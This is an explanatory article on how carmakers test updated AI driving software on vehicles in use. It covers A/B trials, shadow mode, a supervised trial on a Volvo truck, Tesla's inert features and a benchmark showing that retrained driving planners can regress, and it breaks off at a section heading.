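# Testing updated AI driving software on vehicles in use: guarded A/B trials and staged rollout

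## What it means to experiment on vehicles in use

Carmakers can now change a car's software long after they have sold the car. An over-the-air update reaches the vehicle through a mobile or wireless connection, without a workshop visit, and the same connection can carry measurements back. A manufacturer can therefore send a new version to some cars in everyday use, leave the current version on others, compare the two, and then widen the release or reverse it. Software engineers call the general practice continuous experimentation, which means improving software by repeatedly trying variants on systems in real use and deciding from the data they return. The practice developed on websites, where a bad variant loses a sale, but a bad variant on a car can kill someone. When the software is an AI model that drives the car, it is also much harder to tell beforehand what a new version will do differently.

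### From web pages to cars

The basic tool is the A/B test. To find out whether a new checkout page sells more, a web shop randomly assigns half its visitors to the current page (the control group) and half to the new one (the treatment group). Random assignment keeps bias out of the groups, as Issa Mattos, Bosch and Olsson (2018) explain in *Challenges and Strategies for Undertaking Continuous Experimentation to Embedded Systems*, so the shop can use a statistical test to tell whether the new page caused any difference in behaviour.

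Liu (2022), in *Online experimentation in automotive software engineering*, a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, writes the result as an average treatment effect:

ATE = E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0]

Y is whatever the experimenter measures, T is 1 for units with the new version and 0 for units with the current one, and E is the expected value, estimated in practice by the group's average. In Liu's example, the software manages a car's battery and Y is energy use. If cars with the new version average 195 watt-hours per kilometre and the others average 200, the estimated effect is −5 watt-hours per kilometre. Weather, hills and driving style also change energy use, but with enough randomly assigned cars they affect both groups about equally, so their effects cancel when one average is subtracted from the other.

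Liu notes that carmakers have far fewer users to experiment on than web companies, and often want only a subset of those. Web companies look for changes as small as 1–2% in their metrics, but a test on a few dozen cars can rarely detect an effect that small without special methods, such as the one that *Size matters?* (2021) applies to small fleets. A lane-keeping function also relies on road markings, which differ in style and quality from place to place, so two small groups of cars in different towns may perform differently before anyone changes the software. Owners may also have to consent to a change, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

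A web company runs its own servers and can replace their software in minutes. A car's software can be spread across hundreds of electronic control units, the small computers behind functions such as braking and climate control, and suppliers have traditionally written it to the carmaker's specification. Liu, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *An architecture for enabling A/B experiments in automotive embedded software*, describe an energy-management function that depended on six such units, most of them supplier parts. Changing it the usual way took between three months and a year, because the suppliers had to rebuild the software for all six units and someone had to load it into the cars by hand. Where legislation governs the software, the carmaker may also need to renew a certificate. The units also have little spare capacity, since manufacturers choose hardware partly for its unit price.

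Worse braking software may cause a crash, whereas a worse web page only drives a visitor away. The risk extends to people who never agreed to the test, such as a cyclist riding alongside. Traffic also violates an assumption of A/B tests, that each vehicle's result depends only on the version it runs. If a car running the new software brakes without cause, a car behind it running the old software has to brake too, so the new software's fault affects the old software's results.

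In 2016 and 2017, Issa Mattos and colleagues interviewed staff at five companies that build software into machines, including a vehicle manufacturer and a supplier of autonomous-driving software. From the interviews and the literature, they identified twelve obstacles to experimentation. Some were technical, such as missing over-the-air updates and expensive test environments. Others concerned privacy, choosing a good metric, or managers who trust their own opinion over data. For safety-critical parts, all the companies' first advice was not to experiment in the field and to use the earlier test stages instead. This advice covers AI that steers and brakes. A carmaker that wants to try such AI on customers' cars has to show that it can keep the risk down, because the web companies' case for experimenting is not enough on its own.

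### Silent and active trials

A vehicle trial involves production software, the released version that the vehicle normally relies on, and trial software, the new version under test. In silent running, also called shadow mode or open-loop testing, the trial software receives live sensor data and the vehicle logs its output but never acts on it. In an active trial, or closed-loop test, the trial software's output affects the vehicle. According to *Bridging the Experimental Gap* (Giaimo, 2020), another Chalmers thesis, running new software alongside the official version shows how it handles real-world input, while replacing the official version also yields data on how people and the system interact. An A/B test of driving has to be active, because in silent running the treatment cars would drive exactly as the control cars do.

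The usual order of stages puts people at risk as late as possible.

| Stage | What the trial software works on | What its mistakes can do on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Recorded data | Nothing |
| Simulation | A computed world that reacts to its actions | Nothing |
| Silent running | Live sensor data in real vehicles | Little, unless it slows the production software |
| Active trial in a few vehicles | Live data, with influence over the vehicle | Injure occupants and other road users |
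| Wider release | The same, in more vehicles and more conditions | The same, more often |

The last two rows together make a staged rollout, in which the software goes to a small share of vehicles first and then to larger shares if the checks at each stage come out well. Issa Mattos and colleagues recommend a similar sequence for any experiment on a machine: integration tests, simulation, test beds, use inside the company, and only then release to customers.

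There is some evidence that the silent stage catches faults that earlier testing misses. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to software components of embodied agents (AI systems that act through a body, such as robots), first in an isolated sandbox and then in shadow mode. Shadow mode exposed, on average, 8 further cases of unstable retrying and 17 of drift in policy-related behaviour per run. The sandbox had missed them because it lacked live timing and live input. It had already caught every case of another fault, a worsened ability to recover from failure. The study did not test cars, and its counts don't show how often a sandbox would miss faults in a driving model.

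A vehicle can also run some software in shadow mode while other software drives. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), a neural network that had learned to drive in simulation steered a real car, under a safety layer that limited it to 15 km/h in the first tests. Meanwhile, the components that had scored the network's driving during training ran in shadow mode, processing live sensor data and producing scores that had no effect on the car.

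### When the update is a neural network

The risk of a trial depends on whether a human is supervising the driving. With driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, a human supervises the system and corrects its mistakes. In automated driving, which begins at level 3 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International, the system drives within its operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is meant for. A person must still take over on request at level 3, but a level 4 system has to reach safety on its own. A trial of driver assistance therefore has a human safeguard, though an imperfect one, while a trial in a driverless vehicle needs all its safeguards built into the machine.

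What the update changes matters just as much. Many experiments on vehicles have altered settings. An engineer who raises the temperature at which a battery heater switches on knows roughly which measurements to watch, although even there Liu warns that aggressive heating can help the battery but lengthen charging or make the cabin less comfortable. A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical weights, and retraining can alter nearly all of them at once. Engineers therefore have no list of changed lines that shows which behaviours have changed. The new version might take roundabouts more smoothly but brake later for cyclists at dusk, which nobody intended to change. Engineers call this a regression, meaning that the new version does worse at something the old version did correctly.

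A Volvo Cars service bulletin (2025) lists fixes to seatbelt reminders, exterior lights and the saved setting for rain-sensor sensitivity, each of which a technician could check in an afternoon. By contrast, Tesla's release notes for version 14.3 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that the driver must watch at all times, begin with an upgrade to a stage of the neural network's training. According to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), Tesla credits the upgrade with improvements "in a wide variety of driving scenarios". A tester can't tell from that description which scenarios to check, and so has reason to check them all.

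### How the idea reached carmakers

The earliest research that Issa Mattos and colleagues found on experiments in embedded systems, the computers inside machines, dates from 2012. That year, Eklund and Bosch (2012) proposed in *Architecture for Large-Scale Innovation Experiment Systems* that makers of mass-produced devices deploy new functions, collect usage data and decide on the next change in cycles of two to four weeks. They tried the idea on an infotainment system for Volvo, building two layouts of the start screen. Three test drivers used one layout and four used the other. Seven drivers were too few to show which layout was better, but the trial showed that the whole loop, from software variant to logged data, could run in a real vehicle on a function that could not hurt anyone.

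Tesla adopted silent running early. Teslarati's *Tesla pits human vs. computer while cars operate in ‘Shadow Mode’* covered it in October 2016, when Tesla had just put a much more powerful computer into its new cars. Academic work moved more slowly. In *Continuous Experimentation and the Cyber-Physical Systems challenge*, Giaimo, Andrade and Berger (2020) searched the literature up to October 2019 for studies of continuous experimentation on machines that act in the physical world. They kept eight of 403 candidates, published from 2012 to 2018. Most of the eight described needs and difficulties, few proposed solutions, and fewer tested them. Giaimo's thesis then added a prototype on a commercial truck in daily use.

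The first accounts of real A/B tests came soon after. In *Automotive A/B testing*, Issa Mattos, Bosch and colleagues (2020) criticized earlier studies for using hypothetical or toy scenarios, and studied two large carmakers that were running or preparing their first tests. In 2021, Liu, Bosch and colleagues reported on company cars that could switch between two sets of parameters for energy management. They also interviewed staff at two other large manufacturers, which had central databases of measurements from their fleets but no experience with large-scale A/B tests. The tests in these accounts concerned start screens and energy use, and none put a new driving model in charge of a car.

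### What engineers expected

*The Automotive Take on Continuous Experimentation* (Giaimo, Andrade and Berger, 2019) gives the fullest record of what people in the industry hoped for and feared. It describes workshops with 14 developers, team leaders and managers at four companies: two carmakers, a large supplier and a start-up with an autonomous electric vehicle. After a 20-minute introduction, each participant worked alone to write down the benefits and problems they expected continuous experimentation to bring to their work on self-driving vehicles. The group then sorted the notes by theme.

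All four companies expected to release software faster, the only benefit on which they all agreed. Three also hoped for easier testing and closer monitoring of vehicles. All four named regulation and the validation of software against safety standards as obstacles, and all were concerned about protecting data in transit and whether customers would want to be monitored. Three named the difficulty of measuring a change's impact before release, and three named the limited computing power on board. One carmaker had run a pilot project without remote access and had paid a team to visit the vehicles and collect the recordings by hand.

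Only the start-up asked for a fallback, the tested behaviour that a vehicle returns to when the trial software fails or engineers withdraw it. It wanted one because its vehicle would carry nobody who could take over. The established companies may have been relying on the driver, which they can't do once they move to driverless operation.

The researchers later held workshops with 18 more participants at two more companies, a maker of heavy commercial vehicles and an innovation centre for consumer cars. Participants at both again brought up faster release and data protection. Those at the innovation centre raised a new concern about who would be responsible if a vehicle crashed during an experiment. Six companies are a small sample, and the introductory talk may have influenced the answers. The notes record expectations rather than results, so they are better evidence of what held carmakers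 back around 2019 than of how well the method works.

### Carmakers' practice in 2025 and 2026

The means to run such trials have since spread unevenly. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Vehicle software and software-defined vehicles*, dates the turning point to 2017, when Tesla moved from many scattered control units to a centralised, software-led design. Some other carmakers struggled to follow. In 2023 Volkswagen scaled back its plan to write its core software in-house, and in 2025 Ford dropped its "fully networked vehicle" project. BMW and Mercedes-Benz have had an easier time. Volvo Cars is planning for routine updates to millions of customers' electric cars, according to an interview reported by CleanTechnica (2025).

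Vehicles still differ in their hardware. *An OpenSource CI/CD Pipeline for Variant-Rich Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) describes a laboratory set-up that used small robots and hobby-grade chips in place of cars and their control units. Each of two vehicle variants needed its own update package, matched to its units, and the team also tested rollback, which returns vehicles to an earlier software version. In a real fleet, such hardware differences split an already small sample further.

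Tesla offers the most visible example of new driving AI on customers' cars. Quartz reported that Tesla gave version 14.3 to employees first, with a wider release to follow on cars with its newer HW4 computer. S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* confirms that HW4 cars received it. The first customers to get it, in April 2026, appear to have been prominent Tesla influencers, according to Tesla North. This staged rollout can catch gross faults before they reach many people, but it is not an A/B test. Employees and enthusiasts know they have the new version, and they may drive more attentively, or on different roads, than other owners. Tesla may run random comparisons internally, but the public order of release is not evidence that it does.

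Comparing a version's record with the previous version's does not solve the problem either. When Elon Musk praised the system's "exponential" improvement in January 2025, Fortune (2025) pointed out that the older figures included builds from before the end of September 2024, when Tesla replaced hand-written rules for highway driving with a neural network. Since that change, the distance driven on highways between disengagements, when the system stops driving and the human takes over, had grown at a much steadier rate. The newest software also ran only on cars with the HW4 computer, so a comparison with older cars would have mixed the effect of the software with that of the computer.

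## Running trial software without giving it control

A comparison between two groups of cars can confuse the effect of the software with the effects of the computer, the road or the driver. Silent running can avoid this, because the production and trial software can run in the same vehicle and process the same camera images. People are still at some risk, because the trial software shares the vehicle's computers and can slow the production software.

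*Continuous Experimentation for Automotive Software* (Giaimo and Berger, 2020) describes such a trial on a Volvo truck tractor, the front unit of an articulated lorry. A logistics company drove it on public roads around Gothenburg in its daily business. The researchers had fitted it with two computers, five cameras, GPS receivers and two mobile routers. Most of the work ran on the main computer, which had a fast desktop processor and a graphics card. Nobody on the team could visit the truck, so the smaller computer gave them a second way to connect and could restart the main one. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had taken an experiment on an algorithm through a full cycle, from deployment to decision, in a commercial vehicle reachable only by mobile connection.

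### Three programs on one truck

The trial compared object detectors, programs that find and label things such as cars and cyclists in a video image, to see which most accurately recognised objects and road users around the truck. The researchers used publicly available detectors that other developers had trained on COCO, a large public set of labelled photographs.

One detector stood in for the production module. The truck's own functions didn't depend on it, but the researchers treated it as software that nothing else on the computer was allowed to disturb. The other detectors, the experimental modules, received the same live video and logged their results but could not send commands to the truck. The third program, the supervisor, monitored the others and exchanged data with the team.

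The team sent the supervisor a protocol, a file that sets the terms of the trial, such as the share of processor time that an experimental module may use. A session then ran as follows:

1. The supervisor read the protocol and waited for the detectors to start.
2. While they processed video, it measured how well the production module was running and how much computing power the experimental modules were using.
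3. If the production module slowed down, or an experimental module used more resources, the supervisor compared the change with the limits in the protocol.
4. If necessary, it ordered the experimental module to degrade, which means to work less well so as to use less computing power. If the violation was severe, it stopped the trial.
5. At the end of the session, it sent the results to the team.

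Suppose the protocol allows a trial detector 30% of the processor. If the detector's use climbs to 35% at a crowded junction, the supervisor reduces its load, perhaps by limiting it to fewer images per second. If its use jumps to 60% and the production detector begins to fall behind, the supervisor shuts the trial down. The log has to record both events. Otherwise, when the trial detector misses a cyclist because it skipped the image, an analyst might attribute the miss to poor accuracy.

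Because the supervisor runs on the truck, it can stop a trial even when the mobile connection fails. But it protects only the computing resources. It would not have stopped a detector that missed every pedestrian but used little processor time, so software that influences the driving also needs guards that check what the vehicle is about to do.

### From a code change to a moving truck

The logistics company needed its truck on the road, so the team sent all software and collected all data over the mobile network. A carmaker is in a similar position once it has sold a car.

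Each deployment began when a developer saved a change to the shared code. An automated system merged the change with the rest of the software and rebuilt it in about 4 minutes, then took about 7 more to pack the result into a Docker image, a package that holds a program together with everything it needs to run. The team also tested changes on its own machines with recordings from the truck's cameras. The truck then downloaded the image, roughly 5 gigabytes, in about 14 minutes.

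Without the testing, that adds up to 25 minutes, far faster than the energy-management changes that Liu, Bosch and colleagues described. But the comparison favors the truck, because its researchers controlled all the software on their own added computers and needed neither a supplier's help nor a new certificate. They also started the deployment by hand.

The image was so large because it contained uncompressed machine-learning models and supporting software. Docker builds images in layers and downloads only the layers that the receiving computer lacks, so most later downloads were partial. A carmaker with thousands of vehicles would have more reason to shrink the image, since it would pay for the data sent to each one.

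Sending data back can be harder. Giaimo and Berger (2017) reported in *Design Criteria to Architect Continuous Experimentation for Self-Driving Vehicles* that a test run with their laboratory's vehicles could produce around 300 megabytes of sensor data per second, mostly from cameras and radar. An hour at that rate produces more than a terabyte, which would take about two days to upload at the speed the truck downloaded its software.

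A vehicle therefore has to select what it sends. The 2017 design includes a communication gateway, a program that passes only chosen messages to the developers. When comparing two detectors, the vehicle can send the moments when they disagree, along with the matching images. If it sends only these, the team never receives the image when both detectors miss the same pedestrian. A random sample of ordinary driving would help the team find such shared mistakes.

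### What the truck trial found

The researchers ran the trial in short sessions during the truck's normal work and then analysed the results by hand. They judged one experimental detector more accurate than the production module. Because they were testing the process rather than the detectors, they published no accuracy scores. Readers therefore can't tell how large the improvement was, or whether it held at night and in rain.

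The study is good evidence that a small team can send trial software to a working vehicle, run it silently and base a decision on the results. It is much weaker evidence about carmakers' fleets. The trial used one truck, with a human driver and no automated driving. The truck's computer was far more powerful than an ordinary control unit, yet it could run only one or two experimental modules at a time. The software did not follow automotive safety standards. For instance, it requested memory while running, which those standards forbid in safety-critical programs because a request might fail at a critical moment. The only person who operated the trial had also developed it, so the study did not test how easily another engineer could operate it.

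Analysis by hand would not scale to a large fleet. A computer can count how often two detectors disagree, but deciding which one was right still takes a person or a more reliable measurement. A person can check a detector's output by looking at the image. A driving model's planned manoeuvre is harder to judge, because in silent running nobody sees how other road users would have responded to it.

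### Finding the computing time

Giaimo notes in his thesis that the truck's added hardware had enough capacity to run the production and experimental software at the same time. Most cars have little spare capacity. *Considerations about Continuous Experimentation for Resource-Constrained Platforms in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Giaimo, Berger and Kirchner, 2017) proposes three ways to find the computing time: parallel, serial and downsampled execution.

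All three assume that the vehicle's software runs in repeating time slots. In each slot, a module takes in data, processes it and waits for the next slot. Suppose a camera delivers ten images per second, so each slot lasts 100 milliseconds (ms). The results then depend on how long the two detectors take.

| Execution | Time each detector needs per image | Production results per second | Trial results per second |
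|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, on separate processors | Production 60 ms, trial 70 ms | 10 | 10 |
| Serial, when the trial fits in the slot | Production 60 ms, trial 30 ms | 10 | 10 |
| Serial, when the trial doesn't fit | Production 60 ms, trial 70 ms | 10 | 5 |
| Downsampled, with every fifth production slot skipped | Production 95 ms, trial 80 ms | 8 | 2 |

Parallel execution runs the trial software on its own processor, if necessary by pausing a third program the vehicle can temporarily do without. Giaimo and colleagues included this method for completeness and thought few vehicles would have the capacity for it.

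In serial execution, the trial software runs in the time the production software leaves unused. If the production detector uses 60 ms of each slot and leaves 40 ms, a trial detector that needs 30 ms finishes within one slot. One that needs 70 ms runs for 40 ms in the first slot, pauses while the production detector runs again, and finishes in the second slot.

Downsampled execution is used when the production module leaves almost no spare processing time. The vehicle skips some of the production module's runs and uses that time to run the trial software. Giaimo and colleagues expected this to be the most widely applicable method because cars had so little computing power.

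A vehicle could also switch between methods during a trial. An experiment that starts with little data might run serially, then change to downsampling when the calculations become heavier. The choice depends on information about the vehicle and its surroundings that the operating system's scheduler lacks. The scheduler is also designed to share the processor fairly among programs, whereas a trial may need to favour one. The researchers therefore assigned the task to a separate control program. They also wanted each trial to have a domain expert, a person or team that knows the vehicle well enough to choose the method and decide whether the experiment may run on customers' vehicles.

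### When a silent trial becomes a hazard

Downsampling puts people at risk even though the trial software controls nothing, because the production software processes images of the road less often. In the example above, the production detector normally starts on a new image every 100 ms, in which time a car at 90 km/h travels 2.5 metres. When the detector skips a slot, the car travels 5 metres between images. If a child steps into the road just after the last image before the skipped slot, the detector receives its first image of the child up to 2.5 metres later than it would have without the trial. The delay grows if the braking software needs two detections in a row before it acts.

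For this reason, Giaimo and colleagues warned that skipped turns could compromise safety. They suggested first testing how many turns the production module can miss before the modules that depend on its output perform worse. The vehicle should then run the trial only under the conditions tested. For example, if engineers had tested the skipping only on dry motorways in light traffic, the supervisor would have to end the trial when rain began or traffic became heavier.

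This precaution works for changes that the vehicle can detect in time. It works less well for a sudden hazard, such as a person on the motorway, because the first image of that person may arrive in a slot that the production detector skips. A carmaker that can't rule this out should run the production software in every slot and accept fewer results from the trial.

Serial execution carries a smaller risk of the same sort. The vehicle must interrupt any unfinished trial calculation as soon as the production module's next turn begins, and a late interruption delays the production module's start.

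### Why uneven timing spoils the comparison

Giaimo and colleagues also warned that a trial module that runs less often than the production module may not be comparable with it. In the serial case where the trial detector needs 70 ms, the camera captures an image at time zero and the production detector delivers its result at 60 ms. The trial detector then works from 60 to 100 ms, pauses until 160 ms, and finishes at 190 ms. A car at 90 km/h has moved 1.5 metres since the image when the production result arrives, and 4.75 metres when the trial result arrives.

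If an analyst matches the two logs by the time of each result, the trial detector will appear to place objects where they used to be, even though it may have marked every object correctly in the image it received. It also processes only every second image, which makes a cyclist harder to follow from one image to the next. Both effects could make a better detector look worse.

Downsampling can bias the result the other way. The trial uses some of the production detector's turns, so the production detector performs worse than it would in a normal car and the new version looks better by comparison. In the example in the table, the two detectors would process different images unless the vehicle stored an image for the trial detector to process later.

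The researchers propose solving this with a control program that gives both modules the same input and decides when each one runs. It also replaces the real clock with a simulated one, so that both modules calculate as if they had started at the same moment, and adjusts the time stamps on their results where necessary. Analysts can then compare the detectors image by image. They still need a record of the real processing times, because a more accurate detector may be the worse choice if it reports each pedestrian 130 ms later.

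Giaimo and colleagues had not yet tested these methods on a vehicle when they published them in 2017, and the truck trial of 2020 used only parallel execution. Newer hardware may make parallel execution more common. In December 2025, the American electric-car maker Rivian presented a driving processor of its own design that can run up to four AI models at once. It planned to put two of these processors in the driving computer of its R2 vehicles from late 2026. Such a computer might have enough capacity to run a trial model alongside the production model. Models on one chip would still share its memory, so a supervisor would have to check that the trial wasn't slowing the production model. The spare capacity may also shrink over time, since Rivian designed the chip with larger future models in mind.

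### A readiness checklist

Before they equipped the truck, Giaimo and Berger drew up thirteen requirements for experiments on self-driving vehicles, based on published designs and their own laboratory's experience. They considered five necessary for experimentation in particular: logging, sending software to the vehicle, getting data back, ease of operation and a short deployment cycle. The other eight apply to the design and development of self-driving vehicles generally. In 2020 they went through the list again with the truck in mind. The table rephrases their requirements as questions that a team could ask before a silent trial.

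| Requirement | Question before a silent trial | The truck in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Does the log hold what the team needs to compare the versions, including running times? | The modules logged their detections |
| Software to the vehicle | Can the team install and remove trial software remotely? | Yes, by mobile network |
| Data from the vehicle | Can the vehicle return enough results over its usual connection? | Yes, after each session |
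| Ease of operation | Can someone other than the developer start and stop the trial? | It took few commands, but only the developer tried |
| Short deployment cycle | How soon can a correction reach the vehicle? | In about 25 minutes |
| Sensor access | Do both versions receive the same live data? | Yes, from the cameras |
| Vehicle control | Has the team closed every route from the trial software to the steering, brakes and motor? | The software had no access |
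| Reliability | Does the vehicle cope if the trial software or its computer fails? | A second computer could restart the first |
| Testability | Has this exact version run on recorded data? | The team tested changes on old camera recordings |
| Safety | Which measurements end the trial automatically? | Computing use and production performance |
| Scalability | Can the computers and networks carry the extra load? | For one or two experimental modules |
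| Separation of modules | Can engineers replace the trial software without changing anything else? | Yes, the modules only exchanged messages |
| Ease for new developers | Can a new colleague build the same version? | Automated tools did most of the work |

The row on vehicle control reverses the original requirement, because software that drives a vehicle needs access to the controls, but a silent trial is safer without it. The truck's trial software had no such access, and the researchers concluded that faults in the software would have limited consequences for safety.

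A team that meets only the five experimental requirements can run a trial and collect data, but it won't know whether the trial is safe. In 2017 the laboratory's vehicles relied on an emergency button that returned control to a human driver. The researchers envisioned a mechanism that would automatically stop an experiment when it broke predefined safety limits, but they had not begun to build it. The truck's supervisor was a partial version of this mechanism because it had limits only on computing.

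An attacker might use the remote connection to spy on the vehicle or tamper with it. The 2017 study mentions a proposed defence of keeping vehicles offline as much as possible and opening a secure connection only when necessary. This slows the flow of data and may delay an order to end a trial, which is another reason to put the supervisor on board.

The list lacks a separate entry for computing time. A team should add one and write down which execution method it will use, how long each module takes in the worst case, and in what conditions the trial must stop. Giaimo and Berger concluded in 2020 that their criteria held, but they assessed their own list on their own truck, which did not drive itself. The list is more useful for finding gaps in a plan than for proving that a vehicle is ready.

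### Tesla's inert features

Giaimo and Berger looked for similar practice in industry, but the only public information they found about carmakers' software experiments concerned Tesla. "We will often install an 'inert' feature on all our vehicles worldwide," Sterling Anderson, then director of Tesla's Autopilot programme, told a technology conference in San Francisco in May 2016, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Director Makes Several Interesting Comments* (2016). Such a feature could not control any of the car's functions, and engineers could upload it without the owners' knowledge. Tesla watched how it performed over tens of millions of miles before deciding whether to activate it with another over-the-air update.

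*How Tesla Is Rolling Out Self-Driving Cars* (Vanian, 2016) reported from the same talk that Tesla cars with the necessary sensors were covering more than 2 million miles a day. An inert feature on all of them would have gathered those 30 million miles in about two weeks, on a far greater variety of roads than one truck could visit.

Five months later Tesla extended the idea to the self-driving software for its new on-board computer. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reported that the software would run in shadow mode and collect data on when it might have avoided or caused an accident.

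Tesla allowed for a silent stage of less than a week. On January 16, 2017, Elon Musk wrote in a post reproduced by the blog Nerd Vittles that Autopilot was downloading to all cars with the new hardware in a "non-actuating mode" so that Tesla could assess its reliability. He added that the software might start to control the cars by the end of the week if the results looked good. Musk gave no measurable standard for a good result in the post, so outsiders could not check the decision, although Tesla may have had such a standard internally.

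Tesla gave a fuller description in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted in February 2018. Hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing autonomous technology in shadow mode, running features in the background "without actuating vehicle controls". Tesla compared the results with its existing Autopilot and with what the drivers did. Tesla reported no testing in autonomous mode on California's public roads during the 2017 reporting year, and therefore no disengagements. These statements establish that Tesla used shadow mode on a large scale, but they don't include the error rates, computing limits or stopping rules an outsider would need to judge how well the trials worked.

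### What carmakers describe now

Carmakers' more recent statements describe driving-data collection more clearly than they describe silent running. The two are easy to confuse because both send recordings from customers' cars to engineers, but only silent running tests new software on the vehicle's own computer in real time. In data collection, the car records what its sensors detected and what the driver or the production software did, without running an unreleased version.

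Public descriptions can leave unclear whether trial software is running at all. When Volvo launched its EX90 electric car, Zenseact, which develops driving software with Volvo Cars, announced that the car contained a fully autonomous mode called Ride. The mode was at the "data capture stage" and would become available only after validation. That could mean that the self-driving software was running without controlling the car, or only that the car was recording data for the software's later development.

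Rivian's more specific account of its system describes data collection. Its cars send the company's servers driving events that match chosen categories, and software there sorts and labels them. Rivian uses the results to train a large driving model, then transfers what that model has learned to the smaller models in its cars. This helps build the next version, but it doesn't show before release how that version runs in a customer's car.

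In Tesla's latest detailed statement, *Testimony of Lars Moravy*, Moravy (2026) told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that Tesla had trained its driverless software on more than 6.5 billion miles of real-world driving and used over-the-air updates to keep improving its system. The written testimony does not mention shadow mode. Tesla may still use it, but the clearest public evidence of shadow mode on customers' cars dates from 2016 to 2018, before a single neural network handled most of the driving.

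## Deciding whether an updated model may take control

At the end of a silent trial, a carmaker can drop the new version, keep running it silently to collect more data, or start an active trial in a few vehicles. The new version can injure someone only in an active trial, so the team needs positive evidence for starting one, beyond a silent log without alarming entries. The team has to find out whether the new model has lost any ability the production software has, and what would happen if a car acted on its output. Silent running helps answer the first question, but it can't show the consequences of actions no car took.

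### How retraining breaks what used to work

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average error over a set of examples. Suppose the error is the distance between the path the network plans and the path a skilled driver took. The examples are 990 motorway scenes and 10 scenes with a cyclist at a junction. If retraining brings the plan 2 centimetres closer to the driver's path in every motorway scene and moves it 1 metre further away in every cyclist scene, the average error still falls by about a centimetre, so the new model is better by the measure used in training.

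The danger grows when the new examples all come from one kind of situation, as they may when a carmaker gathers recordings to fix a particular fault. Because the same weights produce the car's behaviour everywhere, an adjustment for roundabouts also changes what the network does at traffic lights, and training won't correct that change if the training set has no traffic-light scenes. Engineers can mix in old examples, or freeze the existing weights and train only a small addition to the network.

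### Measuring updates against the version in service

*Continual Drive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such precautions work. Its benchmark, ContinualDrive, covers planners. A planner is the part of the driving software that takes in the positions of nearby road users, a map and a route, and outputs the path the car should follow. The researchers used two learned planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. PlanTF has about 2 million weights, and they trained the starting version themselves. Diffusion Planner has about 6 million, and they started from the version its developers had published.

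They updated each planner seven times in a row, each time on a different group of scenes from nuPlan, a public collection of real driving logs, and compared four methods:

- Full fine-tuning changed all the weights.
- Adapters left the planner's own weights alone and trained small added layers, equal to less than 2% of its size.
- Replay used adapters and mixed in 512 stored examples from each group the planner had already learned.
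- Gradient projection used adapters and removed the part of each training step most likely to disturb earlier groups.

The researchers ran every method on both planners three times, twice with different random seeds and once with the groups in reverse order, which gave 24 final planners. In the open-loop test, each planner received 5,120 recorded scenes, and the researchers measured how far its planned path was from the recorded car's path. In the closed-loop test, each planner drove a simulated car for 20 seconds in each of 64 scenes. The other road users either repeated their recorded movements or, if they were vehicles, followed a simple rule for keeping their distance. The simulator scored each drive from 0 to 1. A drive also counted as a pass if the car caused no collision, stayed on the road, drove in the right direction and made at least a minimum amount of progress.

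The table shows the closed-loop results of the main run, in which other road users repeated their recorded movements. It covers the 56 scenes from the seven groups used in training and leaves out the other eight, which came from a group that no update had trained on.

| Update method | PlanTF score | PlanTF passes lost / gained | Diffusion Planner score | Diffusion Planner passes lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
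| None (version in service) | 0.528 | 32 of 56 passed | 0.823 | 48 of 56 passed |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 19 / 4 | 0.538 | 14 / 3 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 12 / 4 | 0.318 | 28 / 2 |
| Replay | 0.454 | 9 / 5 | 0.828 | 1 / 2 |
| Gradient projection | 0.406 | 9 / 3 | 0.832 | 1 / 3 |

In closed-loop tests, none of the 24 updated planners measurably beat the version in service. The two Diffusion Planner scores slightly above 0.823 are well within the margin of error, and in a repeat test on 630 scenes, those two planners scored 0.820 and 0.829 against 0.851 for the original. Over all 12 PlanTF runs, the updates lost 146 passes and gained 56.

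A carmaker that relied on recorded data would have approved some of these updates. Li and colleagues tried two release gates that approved an update if its planned paths came closer, on average, to those of the recorded drivers. Each gate approved six of the 12 PlanTF updates, and together they approved seven. All seven scored below the original planner in closed loop, three of them by more than the margin of error. One brought the planned paths 1.5 metres closer to the human ones but lowered the closed-loop score from 0.528 to 0.454. A stricter gate, which required an improvement larger than the margin of error, still approved two updates. The open-loop measure also made the opposite error on the full set of recorded scenes, where it rated all 12 Diffusion Planner updates as worse than the original, including those that drove about as well.

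The choice of reference matters too. Researchers who study forgetting often compare a model with itself at the moment when it had just learned each group. For seven updates, the full change in score splits into two parts:

Δ_final = Δ_learned + (6/7) × B

Δ_final is the change from the version in service to the last update, averaged over the seven groups. Δ_learned is the change measured just after the planner trained on each group. B is the average change from that point to the last update, over the six groups that had later updates. For PlanTF, Δ_learned was −0.130 and B was −0.007. The planner had lost about a quarter of its original score, but an engineer who looked only at B would conclude that it had forgotten almost nothing.

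Even a correct average pass rate can hide many changes in individual scenes. In the main run, a typical PlanTF update reversed the pass or fail result in more than a quarter of the scenes outside the group it had trained on, yet the overall pass rate for those scenes changed by at most 6 percentage points. Some of these reversals are due to chance, since two planners trained by the same method from different random seeds disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenes. A carmaker therefore needs to list the scenes that the old version passed and the new one fails, and to know how long that list would be if only the random seed had changed.

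Training on one group of scenes caused most of the loss of accuracy in Diffusion Planner with adapters. It increased the average path error on the other groups by about 8 metres. A later update, in the runs that had one, largely reversed this increase. Testing only the final version would have missed the problem in those runs, but a carmaker that released every update would have sent the less accurate version to customers.

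These results show that ordinary update methods can produce a model that drives worse than the original but still passes a plausible check on recorded data. They don't show that retraining makes driving models worse in general. The planners were small, they received object positions rather than camera images, and the researchers used one fixed training recipe, whereas a carmaker would tune it and keep the best version. Training on all seven groups at once recovered much of the loss but produced no gain over the original. With 56 scenes, the closed-loop test could reliably detect only changes of about 0.14 to 0.17 in the score, and the researchers estimate that detecting a gain of 0.05 would take 63 to 90 scenes per group.

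### Choosing which tests to repeat

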